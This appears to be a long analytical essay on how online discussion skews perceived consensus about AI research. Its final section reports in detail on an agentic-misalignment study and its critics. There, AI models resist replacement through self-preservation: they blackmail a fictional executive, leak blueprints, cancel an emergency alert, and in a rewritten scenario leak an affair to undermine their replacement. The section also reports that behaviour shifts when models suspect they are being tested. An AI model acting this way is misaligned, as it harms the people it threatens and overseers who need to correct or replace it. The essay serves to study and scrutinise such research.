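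The third feed gave people a more accurate idea of how acceptable others found toxic posts, and after the election they enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed did. This feed is a field version of removing the most active accounts to see what is left. The experiment is limited because Bluesky's users lean left and the feeds caused no significant change in what people posted, liked or shared.

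Studies of simulated feeds have made larger claims about behaviour. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* reports four studies with 7,295 participants, in which engagement ranking filled feeds with moral, emotional and partisan political posts. People then overestimated how normal it was to post such things, and this was linked to a stronger intention to do so themselves. The Bluesky experiment measured what people posted over eight weeks and found no such change, which suggests that intentions stated in a simulation are a weak guide to behaviour. The simulations also tested a "bridging" ranking, which favours posts that appeal across divided groups, and found that it made people underestimate how normal it was to post some of the same content. A calm feed can therefore mislead people too, for instance by hiding that many researchers are angry about a paper.

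### Mistaking a few accounts for many

The toxic posts people see online could come from a few prolific accounts or from many ordinary ones. To find out which people assume, Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025), in *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*, asked 1,090 Americans across three studies what share of active Reddit accounts had posted a severely toxic comment over 18 months. The average guess was 41%, while the true figure was 3.1%.

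People were much better at judging how much toxic accounts write. In the first study, they guessed that these accounts wrote 38% of all Reddit content, and the real share was 33%. By the visibility formula, the real figures (3.1% of accounts writing a third of the content) mean that each toxic account posts about 16 times as much as an ordinary one, while the guessed figures (38% of accounts writing 38% of the content) would mean that toxic accounts post no more than anyone else. When each person's pair of guesses is analysed separately, the guessed share of content is 2.6 times the guessed share of accounts, which is a little closer to the real ratio of about 11.

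The size of the error depends on how "severely toxic" is defined. The 3.1% figure uses a strict definition, which covers only comments that software predicted nine in ten people would find toxic. If the threshold is five in ten, 33% of accounts qualify, and the average guess is only eight percentage points too high. Lee and colleagues checked whether people had misunderstood the strict definition by showing 185 participants 20 real comments. The participants were good at identifying the comments that met the definition, yet all but eight still overestimated how many accounts post such comments.

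None of this proves that feeds cause the error. People who spent more time on Reddit were neither more nor less accurate, which is some evidence against the idea that people learn the wrong number from what they see there. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to overestimate small groups of every kind, because they guess towards the middle when unsure of a percentage. Someone who knows nothing about AI safety and has never read a post about it might guess that 30% of its researchers hold a view that 3% hold.

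In the third study, Lee and colleagues randomly assigned some of the 611 participants to read the true figure and similar findings from other research. The rest read about the history of Reddit. People who got the correction felt more positive (a regression coefficient of 0.59 on the survey's scale) and saw slightly less moral decline in the country (−0.23). They were also less likely to misjudge what kind of content other Americans wanted to see spread. Their general cynicism (−0.03) and trust in human nature (−0.02) did not change. They had also read that most people never share toxic content, so some of the improvement may just reflect people repeating what they had read.

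Campaigns that tell the public how many climate scientists agree use a similar kind of correction. Such corrections require a trustworthy number. Here the number came from Reddit's records, but for most contested AI findings nobody has surveyed the relevant experts.

### Many reports from one source

People may also count reports without asking where they came from. In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) gave 240 people invented news articles about Japan's economy. One group read four articles predicting growth, each citing a different expert, and one article predicting the opposite. Another group read the same mix, but all four optimistic articles cited the same expert. A baseline group read one article on each side. Everyone then rated, from 0 to 100, how far they agreed that the economy would keep improving.

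Participants gave the four articles with a shared expert almost as much weight as four articles with separate experts. If they had discounted the repetition completely, they would have treated the four articles with a shared expert like one article. Yousif and colleagues ran four more experiments of the same size to see when repetition would have this effect. The table gives the increase in agreement over the baseline group, in points.

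| What people read | Four reports, four sources | Four reports, one source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| News articles about Japan's economy | 15 | 13 |
| Student essays about a Swedish tax | 12 | 11 |
| The economy articles, with a question about sources before the rating | 14 | 11 |
| The economy articles, among people who had just called separate sources more believable | 20 | 14 |
| Local news about a bear on a school campus | 23 | 4 |

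Every essay in favour of the tax used the same six facts, so participants were not responding to extra information in the additional articles. They also remembered the sources well, so they had not simply failed to notice the repetition.

In the bear example, unlike the others, people correctly gave four reports that traced back to one student's sighting little more weight than a single report. Yousif and colleagues suggest that the illusion of consensus is strongest when a claim is hard to check by direct observation, as many disputed claims about AI findings are. A transcript can settle whether a model produced a threatening message in a test, but whether the message shows that the model is dangerous is harder to check, like the outlook for Japan's economy.

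It is not always foolish to give repetition some weight. If four journalists independently pick the same expert, the expert may be unusually good.

The experiments give stronger evidence that people discount shared sources too little than that they don't discount them at all. In the first, the gap between separate and shared sources was 2 points, with a standard error of about 3. The true gap could therefore be as large as 8 points, or about half the effect of four separate sources. The gap was in the direction of some discounting in all four experiments without the bear. When Yousif and colleagues excluded the highest and lowest fifths of ratings in the third experiment, the discount became statistically significant, and they got the same result in a repeat.

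*The Illusion of Consensus*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, lists only one outside attempt to reproduce the work, and it failed. Boyce and colleagues reported it in 2023 in a collection of student projects. One failed student replication isn't enough to reject five experiments, but the exact size of the illusion is uncertain.

In *How Convincing Is a Crowd?*, which came closer to a real feed, 78 American adults each judged 60 real-world claims after reading mock social media posts. The posters disagreed, agreed independently or agreed on the basis of shared sources. Nearly all participants moved their beliefs towards the consensus. The 60 judgements from each person let the researchers look at individuals as well as averages, so the result is unlikely to come from a few gullible people.

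### An experiment with an AI safety paper

These experiments give fairly good evidence that ranking changes which posts people see, that a distorted feed can distort their idea of what others feel, and that repetition from one source can persuade them. But none of the experiments varied the online reactions that readers saw to the same AI safety paper. It is still a guess that these effects together give people a false impression of what AI researchers think.

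In a fairly simple direct test, everyone would read the same summary of a preprint, followed by ten replies from researchers. Half the readers would see eight replies supporting the result and two criticising it, and the other half would see the reverse. Both sets would need the same arguments, as the student essays about the tax had. Otherwise a change in opinion might come from a good objection rather than the number of people making it. Another comparison could keep eight critics but vary whether they all cite one blog post or each report a separate check.

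The number of readers needed depends on the size of the effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $d$ standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level, an experiment needs about

$$n = \frac{16}{d^2}$$

people in each group. Four articles with one source moved Yousif and colleagues' readers by about 0.6 standard deviations compared with the baseline, and an effect that large would need only about 45 people per group. An effect like the 0.12 that Gauthier and colleagues found after seven weeks would need about 1,100, and one like the 0.027 in Stray and colleagues' experiment would need about 22,000. Showing people a page of replies is therefore affordable. A test on live feeds would be much harder, especially with AI researchers as the participants, because there may not be enough of them.

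Readers would need to say both whether they think the result is correct and what percentage of AI safety researchers they think accept it, because the replies might change one answer and not the other. The experimenters would also have to survey AI safety researchers about the same preprint. Without that survey, they could show that the replies changed readers' estimates of expert opinion, but not whether the estimates became more accurate.

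## Measurements of who is heard in online discussion of AI

Experiments can show that a skewed feed misleads people, but not how skewed real discussions of AI are. Researchers have studied this by counting posts, views, citations and co-authors. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) describes the study of AI discourse at scale as still relatively small. The existing studies concern a model release, layoffs, machine learning papers and data centres rather than a particular safety finding, so applying them to an argument about METR's chart means assuming that people behave similarly there.

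### How much a few people post

The best counts come from Bluesky, which lets outsiders collect its public posts. In *Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky*, Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez (2026) followed six AI-related groups and eleven academic ones. They found members through starter packs, lists of accounts that users compile for others to follow, and counted posts containing "DeepSeek" in January and February 2025. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its R1 model on 20 January. A week later, its app topped Apple's US download chart and AI shares fell sharply.

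Most members never mentioned it. The table shows six of the larger responses. Its last column is estimated from each group's size and average number of posts.

| Group | Members | Share who posted | Posts by the most active account | That account's share of the group's posts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General AI | 1,322 | 21.1% | 137 | 9% |
| AI activists (pro) | 349 | 19.8% | 50 | 14% |
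| AI activists (anti) | 588 | 16.0% | 50 | 15% |
| AI research | 1,826 | 10.7% | 137 | 17% |
| Computer science | 2,822 | 9.7% | 97 | 8% |
| Engineering | 2,411 | 7.3% | 137 | 22% |

The most active account in the AI research group posted about 300 times as much as the average member but wrote only a sixth of the group's posts. That share is much smaller than in the invented example, where one person wrote two-thirds of a discussion. However, three groups have the same maximum of 137 posts per member, and the groups share some members, so one person may well have been the most active in all three.

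A member who never mentioned DeepSeek on Bluesky might have been uninterested, or might have discussed it on X. The counts also don't show whether a post praised the model, criticised it or just linked to the news.

A burst of posts can come from people prompting one another or from many people reacting separately to the same event. Huynh and colleagues tried to separate these with a model borrowed from epidemiology, in which the rate at which a silent member starts posting is

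$$\beta e + \mu$$

Here $e$ is the number of accounts the person follows that have posted on the topic in the past day, $\beta$ is the influence of each one, and $\mu$ is the influence of everything else, such as the news. The researchers estimated $\mu$ on the day of the stock market fall using members who followed nobody who was posting about DeepSeek at the time. They combined $\beta$ with how long people stayed active and how well connected the group was to get a reproduction number, like the one used for diseases. If this number is above 1, a burst can grow through the group's own connections.

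The two activist groups reacted almost equally strongly to the news, at 112 and 110 times their usual rates. But the reproduction number peaked at 1.81 among AI's supporters and 1.08 among its opponents, and the supporters' burst was larger and lasted longer. Economists reacted more strongly than either group, at 342 times their usual rate, but their reproduction number was only 1.03. If the model is right, two equally large waves of posts about a paper could contain very different amounts of independent judgement.

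These estimates are rough, however, and the difference between 1.81 and 1.08 is suggestive at best. The model counts anything people saw in a ranked feed, or from accounts outside their group, as a reaction to the event. It also overestimates the number of participants in the general AI group by a factor of 2.4. Huynh and colleagues give no margins of error.

The rules for collecting posts can hide how much a few accounts dominate a discussion. Two researchers who mapped AI discussion on X in November 2025 started with about 50 hand-picked accounts and used data on who followed whom to find more. They gathered about 400,000 posts from about 740 accounts and had an AI model sort the accounts into five clusters by outlook. But they took at most 1,000 posts from each account, which limited the influence of anyone who posted more, and left out accounts with over 300,000 followers, which might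 dominate through reach. Their map can help identify which views exist, but it can't be used to measure how much of the discussion each one fills.

The same project compared claims about AI on Bluesky and Truth Social, a site popular with American conservatives. According to its text, 64% of the Bluesky claims were very negative. A reader pointed out that the chart above the text seemed to put 64% under "somewhat negative" and only 15% under "very negative". The Bluesky claims are mostly negative in both versions, but much less strongly so if the chart is right.

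### Whose posts travel

In the study of AI layoffs mentioned earlier, Bose compared the reach of posts on X in May 2026 from two groups of ten accounts. The first group was executives, investors and researchers who stress AI's benefits, and the second was journalists, critics and others who stress job losses. Each post's score was its likes, plus twice its reposts, plus 1.5 times its quote-posts. Across 96 posts, the first group's average score was 3.12 times the second group's.

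The comparison almost certainly rests on three accounts instead of twenty. Bose reports that the job-loss posts came from accounts with an average of 725,000 followers, the exact figure listed for one journalist, Trung Phan. On the other side, 49 posts from Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and 12 from OpenAI's, Sam Altman, would produce exactly the reported average of 6,747,541. Bose acknowledges that several accounts returned no posts. The result therefore mainly shows that two of the most famous executives in technology get more likes than one journalist, which is weak evidence about optimists and critics in general.

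Bose argues that followers don't explain the whole gap, because it falls only to 2.69 after a correction for them. But the correction divides each score by the logarithm of the follower count, which turns a ninefold difference in followers into a difference of about 16%. Dividing by the follower count itself would reverse the result, with the job-loss posts getting roughly three times as much response per follower. The uncorrected scores are the better guide to who gets heard, since a large following is part of a person's reach. Testing whether X favours one side's message would instead require comparing accounts of similar size.

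When Bose searched for posts by keyword, the gap almost disappeared, with a ratio of 1.09 across 392 posts. A comparison of 647 Reddit posts gave a ratio of 0.98. Bose attributes the keyword result to spam and irrelevant posts. Alternatively, ordinary people on the two sides may get about the same response, and the gap may come only from celebrities.

One post can get more attention than thousands of others. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned in a thread on X that explained Coxon's safety concerns. According to Axios' *Elon Musk's X is the AI community group chat* (2026), the post got over 100 million views. A colleague added that AI had a more than 10% chance of killing all humans within a decade, and the two prompted a burst of news coverage. View counts can include the same person several times, so far fewer than 100 million people may have seen the thread.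 Even so, anyone looking for a vocal minority by counting posts would have missed this thread.

### Prominent people and the public

Prominent people in AI do not necessarily represent the public. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) compared 330 Americans, who matched the US population in age, sex, ethnicity and political leaning, with the 100 people on *Time* magazine's 2023 list of the most influential people in AI. The paper calls these 100 people "influencers", but they are mostly company founders, researchers, officials and artists, and the study did not measure their online reach.

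Members of the public feared AI getting out of control, while the people on the list emphasized regulation more. Younger people, academics and non-billionaires on the list had views closer to the public's. Moreira and colleagues suggest that talk of regulation seems to deflect attention from making money from AI, but they can't determine motives from their data.

The two groups' hopes and fears were also collected differently. The public stated theirs directly on a website. For the people on the list, three of the researchers read magazine interviews about each person's work and picked out hopes and fears. A founder who dreads losing control of AI might well spend an interview talking about regulation as a way to prevent it. Part of the difference between the groups may therefore be that the public named fears while the people on the list discussed remedies.

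Short videos give a better idea of what reaches people who don't follow AI closely. Free Systems' *Memes > Doom* used language models to classify the transcripts of about 25,000 videos about AI posted on YouTube and TikTok in 2026. The videos had more than two billion views in total, and those that embraced AI outnumbered those that opposed it by about three to one.

Existential risk made up only 8% of the opposing content when weighted by views, behind complaints about stolen art (22%), deepfakes and misinformation (19%) and lost jobs (13%). If the three-to-one ratio also holds for views, existential risk accounts for about 2% of all views. Many of the most popular videos on the subject show well-known figures such as the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, or summarise their views, so viewers who come across the topic often hear from the same few people.

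The ratio of supporters to opponents is less reliable. The team found the videos by searching for keywords linked to positive or negative feelings about AI, so a different list might have produced a different ratio. Memes and visual effects, such as a dancing panda, made up 43% of the videos that embraced AI, and the people who posted them may not have formed an opinion about the technology. One reader of the study objected that views aren't endorsements, because a video with two million views may have comments that mostly mock it.

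### Papers that large accounts share

Many AI researchers rely on a few accounts to find new papers. Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, studied two of these on X, run by AK and Aran Komatsuzaki, who mostly post links to other people's new papers. By October 2023, AK had shared 9,171 papers and Komatsuzaki 1,273. Half of the posts appeared within a day of the paper's release.

The researchers paired each shared paper with an unshared one from the same year and conference or journal. They also matched the pairs on number of authors, how often the authors had been cited before, and topic, which a language model judged from the title and abstract. The papers AK shared had a median of 24 citations, against 14 for their matches. The papers Komatsuzaki shared had a median of 31, against 12. The two results are not independent, because AK had also shared 65% of Komatsuzaki's papers.

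People who read new papers all day may be good at spotting the ones that others will use, so the papers AK posts might have averaged ten more citations than the matched papers even without the posts. Suppose that in every field, useful papers get 30 citations and the rest get 10, whoever shares them. If 70% of AK's choices are useful and only 20% of the matched papers are, AK's choices will average 24 citations and the matched papers 14. These invented numbers reproduce the size of the observed gap even though sharing has no effect in the example.

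Matching removes only the differences that the researchers recorded. Two papers on the same topic at the same conference can still differ in whether they come with working code or from a famous laboratory. Weissburg and colleagues could not match on institutions because the institutional data were too incomplete.

Conference reviewers' scores, used as a check on quality, did not differ significantly between shared and unshared papers. However, both papers had scores in only 939 of 7,222 pairs. The scores may also be a poor guide to whether hundreds of people will build on a paper, because reviewers judge whether it is sound and original.

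The researchers then used the review scores to correct for hidden differences between shared and unshared papers, by subtracting any advantage that shared papers had in those scores. Before the correction, sharing raised a paper's chance of being in the most-cited half by 19 percentage points and its chance of being in the top tenth by 9. After the correction, the estimates were smaller but still above zero. The correction works only if whatever makes AK choose a paper affects its review scores as much as its citations. That assumption would fail if AK were good at spotting papers that reviewers undervalue, as a good curator would be.

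Randomised trials avoid this problem. Weissburg and colleagues cite two from other fields, published in 2016 and 2023, that found no detectable effect of tweets on citations. The accounts in those trials had far fewer followers than AK, and AI researchers use X more than most scientists do, so a real effect in AI remains plausible. AK could settle the question with fairly little effort by listing papers worth sharing and tossing a coin to decide whether to share each one.

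Later work supports both explanations. *A High-Scale Assessment of Social Media and Mainstream Media in Scientific Communication* (2025) found that scientists with more followers tweet papers with higher impact, as do scientists whose own work is cited more. Popular scientists might choose better papers, or their posts might make the papers popular. *GitScholar* (2026) found that, in data from 2019, likes on Twitter were only weakly related to the later citations of AI papers, and many papers with no likes were later cited often. That suggests a paper can do well without attention on Twitter, though the platform, now called X, has changed a great deal since 2019.

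Citations also measure attention rather than agreement. A disputed safety paper that AK shared could collect hundreds of citations from people explaining what is wrong with it.

### Who connects safety and ethics researchers

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, by Roytburg and Miller, measures how much people who study future dangers from AI work with people who study its present harms. It draws on 6,442 papers on either subject from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and includes only the 4,564 people who wrote at least two of those papers. Among pairs of these people who had written a paper together, 83.1% were in the same field.

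Part of that figure comes from the method. Roytburg and Miller classify papers by counting safety and ethics keywords, and classify authors by their papers. Co-authors share their paper's keywords, so they are likely to get the same label whatever they think of each other's fields. The percentage also overstates the division, because 51% of the authors had a mixed record.

The paper's other main result is that few people connect the two fields. Roytburg and Miller traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers and found that 58.0% passed through the best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people. But when they shuffled the field labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%. Most of the concentration therefore exists because a few people in AI have many co-authors, and only about five percentage points are related to the division between safety and ethics. A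 better sign of separation is that 16.9% of safety-ethics pairs were connected within five steps, compared with 21.5% under shuffled labels.

Roytburg and Miller also call the connection fragile, because the share of chains passing through the top 1% falls to zero once they remove the 100 best-connected authors. This drop was inevitable because those 100 included all 46 people in the top 1%, and it also occurred with shuffled labels.

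Co-authors are often the first to criticise a paper, before anyone else can read it. If safety researchers mostly write with one another, they may hear an ethics researcher's objection only after publication, perhaps in an angry thread, where it may be easier to dismiss. Each group could then overestimate how widely a finding is accepted. The few people who work in both fields would have unusual influence over which outside objections are considered.

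All of this is inference, because Roytburg and Miller measured co-authorship, not who reads whom. A safety researcher can follow many ethics researchers on Bluesky without co-authoring a paper with any of them. The study also leaves out preprints. Counting who replies to whom about a particular preprint would provide more direct evidence.

### Two hundred accounts with almost no audience

On 27 August 2026, X said it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese fake accounts, 200 of which were posting about American AI and energy policy. The posts complained about electricity prices and data centre companies' profits. The next day, Axios published *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026), a headline that implies the posts had affected American opinion.

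Darren Linvill, who studies online disinformation at Clemson University, searched an archive of suspended accounts for an obscure hashtag visible in X's screenshots. He found it in 90 posts, all from January, according to *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* (Stan, 2026). Linvill identified at least 59 of the accounts. None had received any engagement, and he concluded that no real people had seen the posts. By contrast, X's announcement of the accounts had 3.2 million views within days.

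These accounts had a reach $m$ of about zero in the visibility formula, so their share of what people saw was also about zero, no matter how many there were. Linvill checked fewer than a third of the 200 accounts, and a post without likes can still have had a few readers. But X could easily have released the numbers if any of the other accounts had done much better.

Earlier evidence supports this. In June, OpenAI reported that people linked to China were using ChatGPT to write posts against data centres. According to Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026), the company said that the posts gained little traction and that the debate already existed. That month, Linvill told Michigan Public that a search for a coordinated Chinese effort hadn't found much (*The theory taking the rich by storm*, 2026).

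Posts from fake accounts often get little attention. DiResta, in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, describes six networks that Twitter linked to China and Iran before the 2022 US elections. They posted 705,864 tweets, and 84% got no likes. The most successful tweet drew 31,303 reactions, so a few posts can still get a lot of attention.

DiResta, who worked on many such investigations, warns that evidence of effort does not show impact. Politicians were already describing the 200 accounts as 200,000 that were manufacturing opposition to data centres. In a Harvard and MIT poll cited by Axios, 32% of Americans opposed data centres in their area and 40% supported them. Ninety unread posts cannot explain opposition from nearly a third of the country, and blaming bots for it dismisses the views of many real people.

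### What the data miss

These studies record almost nothing about people who read without posting. View counts include them but don't show what they thought. If nine in ten members of an AI research group never mention the biggest AI story of the month, the group's posts about it are a small, self-selected sample of its members' opinions.

Researchers also study the sites they can get data from. Bose could get only seven days of posts from X because it limits access. DiResta recalls that Twitter used to give outside researchers the posts from fake networks it had removed. The Stanford Internet Observatory published over 70 analyses of such takedowns and similar operations between 2019 and 2024. In August 2026, X named none of the accounts it had found, and Linvill had to reconstruct their activity from a hashtag in a screenshot. Researchers study Bluesky in detail because it is open, but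 their results may not hold on X.

Private conversations are even harder to observe. Researchers discuss new papers in company chat channels, group messages and emails, where they can admit doubts that they wouldn't post publicly. If twenty people criticise a paper on the same afternoon, they may have reached their views separately, or one of them may have sent the others a draft. Their public posts would look much the same either way, and might not reveal whether anyone had been paid.

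## Disputed studies and how they were received

Counts of posts and views can show who dominates a discussion, but not how descriptions of a result change as people repeat them. Three results from 2025 are famous enough to follow from publication to correction. Anthropic reported that AI models would blackmail an executive in a fictional office, Apple reported that "reasoning" models broke down on harder puzzles, and METR reported how fast AI agents were improving at long tasks. The blackmail result suits people worried about AI and the puzzle result suits people who think it is overrated, while both groups have used METR's graph of agents' progress.

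### The blackmail experiment

In June 2025, Anthropic published a full study of 16 models from several developers, a month after the blackmail test appeared in the system card for its model Claude Opus 4.

Each model played "Alex", an AI system that reads a fictional company's email and can send messages without human approval. In the main version, Alex's instructions give it the goal of serving American interests. Alex learns from the emails that the company is moving away from that goal, that a new executive, Kyle, will replace Alex later that day with a system that shares the company's new aims, and that Kyle is having an affair.

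The researchers wrote the emails so that blackmail would seem the only way to protect Alex's goal. In them, colleagues had already tried to change Kyle's mind, the chief executive and the board were out of reach, and the people next in line for Kyle's job held the same views.

The model faced two pressures, the threat of replacement and a conflict between its goal and the company's. The table shows how often each model used blackmail in 100 runs with both pressures and in 100 runs with only the threat.

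| Model | Threat and goal conflict | Threat only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 87% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 86% | 45% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 67% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% |
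| Claude Opus 3 | 51% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 10% | 1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% |

The average across the 16 models was 62% with both pressures and 33% with only the threat. With neither pressure, no model blackmailed anyone.

In another scenario, a model faced a goal conflict but no threat, and could leak military blueprints to a company that shared its goal. Every model leaked them, at rates ranging from 4% to 100% of runs. The researchers also tried a version they called extremely contrived, in which Kyle is trapped in a server room and the model can cancel the emergency alert. Most of the ten models in that test cancelled it in more than half of their runs.

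Anthropic's researchers named this behaviour agentic misalignment. They wrote that it came from deliberate strategic reasoning rather than confusion, and that its appearance in models from different companies pointed to a fundamental risk. They also acknowledged that they had forced models to choose between failure and harm, and had placed the important facts so close together that a model might treat them as facts it was meant to use. They knew of no such case in real use, and wrote that their research "in no way suggested that models have a penchant for blackmailing people spontaneously".

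In one experiment, the researchers told Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in a test. It wrote that the situation was real in 21.4% of 500 runs and blackmailed Kyle in 55.1% of those. It wrote that it was in a test in 64.8% of runs and blackmailed him in 6.5% of those. This gap could mean that artificial tests understate the danger. But raising the question of a test also made a large difference. By the same figures, the model blackmailed Kyle in 16 to 30% of all runs, depending on what it did when it gave no verdict, far below its usual rate of at least 86%.

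The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) quotes an unnamed member of Anthropic's alignment team, who told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point of the work was to have results for policymakers "visceral enough to land with people". That aim is a reason to check how the researchers presented the numbers, but it has no bearing on whether the models wrote the messages.

### From five models to all of them

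The headlines began with the system card. Fortune (2025) describes some saying that the model "will scheme" and had "resorted to blackmail". Nolan (2025), an early story, was headlined *Anthropic’s new AI model threatened to reveal engineer’s affair*. The headline doesn't mention that the engineer was fictional, although the summary below it refers to a fictional test.

The full study included blackmail rates that reporters could quote. Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, kept the "up to" and specified that the rate applied when the models' goals or existence were threatened. Live Science's headline, *Threaten an AI chatbot and it will lie, cheat*, generalized from the particular models tested to chatbots in general. The article did report a much lower rate of 12% for Llama 4, but Llama reached that rate only after the researchers added to its prompt. With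 the same prompt as the other models, it never blackmailed anyone.

Some of the exaggeration probably started with Anthropic's presentation. The first chart in its post shows five models, all with blackmail rates of 79% or more, and the chart of all 16 comes much later. Seven of the eleven models missing from the first chart had lower rates than any of the five. In a legal commentary, LawAI, a research institute, called blackmail "nearly ubiquitous" on the basis of five models from five companies. A LessWrong post defending the study, *contrived evaluations are useful evaluations*, stated that all models had rates above 80%, but only five of the 16 did.

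The errors continued into the following year. In May, Rogelberg (2026) wrote in the Fortune story *'Maybe me too'* that "Across 16 models, Claude threatened blackmail in up to 96% of scenarios", which merges 16 models into one. On Fox Business, Betsy Atkins, who chairs Google Cloud's advisory board, said that every model had "burrowed into systems they were not authorized to get access to". But the researchers had given the models access to the emails, and the blackmail scenario did not require breaking into anything.

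Some people did pass on the caveats. Willison, for example, quoted the one about Chekhov's gun with approval.

### The two hundred prompts

The best-known attack on the blackmail study came from David Sacks, the White House's AI czar in 2025 and later co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. In October 2025, Sacks had already accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). In 2026, according to Fox Business' *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios*, he said that the researchers "had to iterate on the prompt over 200 times" to get a headline-grabbing result, that blackmail was the only logical outcome, and that the model was following instructions rather than scheming.

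The figure of "over 200" almost certainly goes back to one of the researchers. When the study came out, its lead author, Aengus Lynch, posted a thread on X, reproduced by the blogger thezvi in *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, that began "After iterating hundreds of prompts to trigger blackmail in Claude". Lynch explained that getting models to blackmail anyone "wasn't trivial" and listed the details the team had added to make harmful actions look like the only option. Anthropic also said in its post that the team kept changing the prompts to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave. The number 200 appears in neither the thread nor the post, so "over 200" looks like a more precise-sounding version of "hundreds". Sacks was right that the team had engineered the scenario, but the researchers had announced this themselves.

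The 96% figure can't be an estimate of how often Claude blackmails people in ordinary use, because the researchers searched at length for a situation in which it would. The search also doesn't mean that blackmail occurs in one situation out of 200, because the rejected prompts were earlier drafts of the same story, not a sample of how people use Claude.

The prompt still reliably produces blackmail from Claude Opus 4, however long it took to write. If a prompt really led to blackmail half the time, the chance of seeing it in 96 or more of 100 runs would be about 3 in $10^{24}$, and would remain negligible even across 200 attempts. The search is therefore different from a scientist running 200 experiments and publishing the one that succeeded by luck.

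The search also can't explain the results for other companies' models. The researchers adjusted the prompts using Claude, then gave them unchanged to the other models, and Gemini 2.5 Flash matched Claude's 96%. This surprised Lynch, and thezvi considers it the strongest reason not to dismiss the result as a quirk. If anything, a search that included Gemini might have found a prompt that worked even better on it.

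The claim that blackmail was the only logical result is too strong. Given the same emails, four models chose it in 15% of runs or fewer. Claude Opus 4 also blackmailed Kyle in 37% of runs after being explicitly told not to use personal affairs as leverage, which is hard to describe as following instructions. Sacks's claim is easier to defend if it is only that the scenario pushed the models hard towards blackmail, as the researchers said it did.

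Finally, Sacks argued that a year had passed without any examples "in the wild". The researchers had reported none in their study either. Lynch said this was because most AI agents could not yet send emails freely or act without human approval. The absence of cases is therefore only weak evidence about what models would do with more freedom, though it is good evidence that AI blackmail was not a common problem.

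The criticism seems to have made some people doubt that the result was real. In a forum thread titled *Was Anthropics case study where agents used blackmail to avoid shutdown debunked?*, someone answered that it had not been, but that the behaviour appeared only under very extreme conditions. The answer relied on Lynch's thread, so people used the same sentence about hundreds of prompts both to attack the study and to defend it.

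The LessWrong post that got the rates wrong also included a sensible proposal for measuring difficulty better: timing how long different people take to get a model to blackmail someone. Sacks's argument would fail if ordinary users often managed it by accident, and would be much stronger if experts needed weeks.

### Lessons from apes

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute made a more careful criticism in *Lessons from a Chimp*. They compared research on AI "scheming" (covertly and strategically pursuing unintended goals) with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee, Washoe, famously signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs. Funding for the field then disappeared.

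Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in scheming research, including reliance on striking anecdotes, missing control conditions, vague theory and exaggerated interpretation. One of their examples is the story that GPT-4 hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit and lied to them by claiming to be blind. People who repeat the story often omit that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model.

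Critics of the blackmail study mainly object that it reveals little about propensity, meaning how inclined a model is to do something without being pushed into it. They compare the model to an actor, who may play a gangster convincingly without being inclined to violence. They also argue that menacing stories make ordinary behaviour look sinister. In one example, a model is told to recommend one dessert but has information that another is better, and it wavers between the two. They consider this harmless behaviour formally equivalent to many results that researchers present as resistance to shutdown.

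Some of these criticisms fit the blackmail study less well than others. The study had control conditions, and removing both pressures eliminated the blackmail. The dessert comparison also leaves out that a model with email access could hurt someone by sending a threat, whatever its reason. Summerfield and colleagues acknowledge that not every criticism applies to every paper. They also write that they want better methods because they take the risks seriously, so their paper is poor support for the claim that AI scheming is a myth.

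Critics also say that most of the papers reporting scheming come from a small, overlapping group of authors in a close community. By the formula for dependent opinions, ten such papers may provide far less evidence than ten independent ones. The objection is weaker for results that outsiders can rerun, as they can with Anthropic's blackmail experiment, because Anthropic released its code. *From 8B to Frontier*, a LessWrong post, describes a rerun that eventually covered 22 models and about 7,000 responses. In one small model, Ministral 8B, permissive instructions raised the blackmail rate from 18% to 68%. The behaviour therefore also appeared outside Anthropic's laboratory, but it depended heavily on the wording of the instructions.

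The most informative test of whether the scenario was too contrived came from the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, who called the research "deeply, offensively unserious work". Nostalgebraist rewrote the story to make it more realistic, with more professional characters, a less rushed timetable and a routine switch from Claude to an OpenAI model. In 30 runs, Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail only once, but in about half it tried to undermine the switch, often by leaking the affair to other employees. Nostalgebraist found this more alarming than Anthropic's results.

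Nostalgebraist then removed a passage from one version's instructions. The passage told the model to consider what its situation meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. In ten runs without it, the model showed no sign of self-preservation. In Anthropic's original scenario, however, the blackmail continued without the passage, as Lynch had also reported. The samples are tiny, but they suggest that the blackmail depended partly on the scenario's plot, while a single ordinary-looking instruction could produce a milder resistance to replacement.

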